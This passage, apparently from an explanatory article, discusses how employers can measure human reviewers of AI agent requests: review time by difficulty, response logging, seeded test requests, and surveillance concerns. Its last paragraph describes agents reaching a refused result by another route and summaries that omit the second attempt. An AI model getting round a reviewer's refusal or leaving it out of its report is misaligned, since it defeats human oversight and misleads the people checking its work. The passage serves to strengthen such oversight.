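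Review time is more informative when the employer groups decisions by difficulty. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on both a one-line edit and a change to a live database is probably not examining the second. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers request more information when the stakes rise. AWS recommends logging when the system notified the reviewer and when the reviewer responded, but the interval between the two includes any time the request spent unopened, so the log should also record when the reviewer opened it.

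Seeded tests also help explain a falling refusal rate, because the employer controls what is wrong with the planted requests. If refusals of real requests fall while the catch rate holds steady, a better agent is a more likely reason than less careful review.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that measures become less reliable once people treat them as targets. An employer could reduce both problems by reporting results by team and keeping them out of pay decisions. Reviewers could still see their own results privately, since they may not realise how much they miss.

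Organisations often neglect what happens after a refusal. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies a request. Suppose a reviewer refuses 76 of 100 dangerous requests, but the agent gets the same result by another route after 19 of those refusals. The logged catch rate is 76%, although only 57 of the 100 harmful results were prevented. To find the 19 workarounds, someone has to check what changed in the files, accounts or messages after each refusal, because the agent's own summary may leave out the second attempt.
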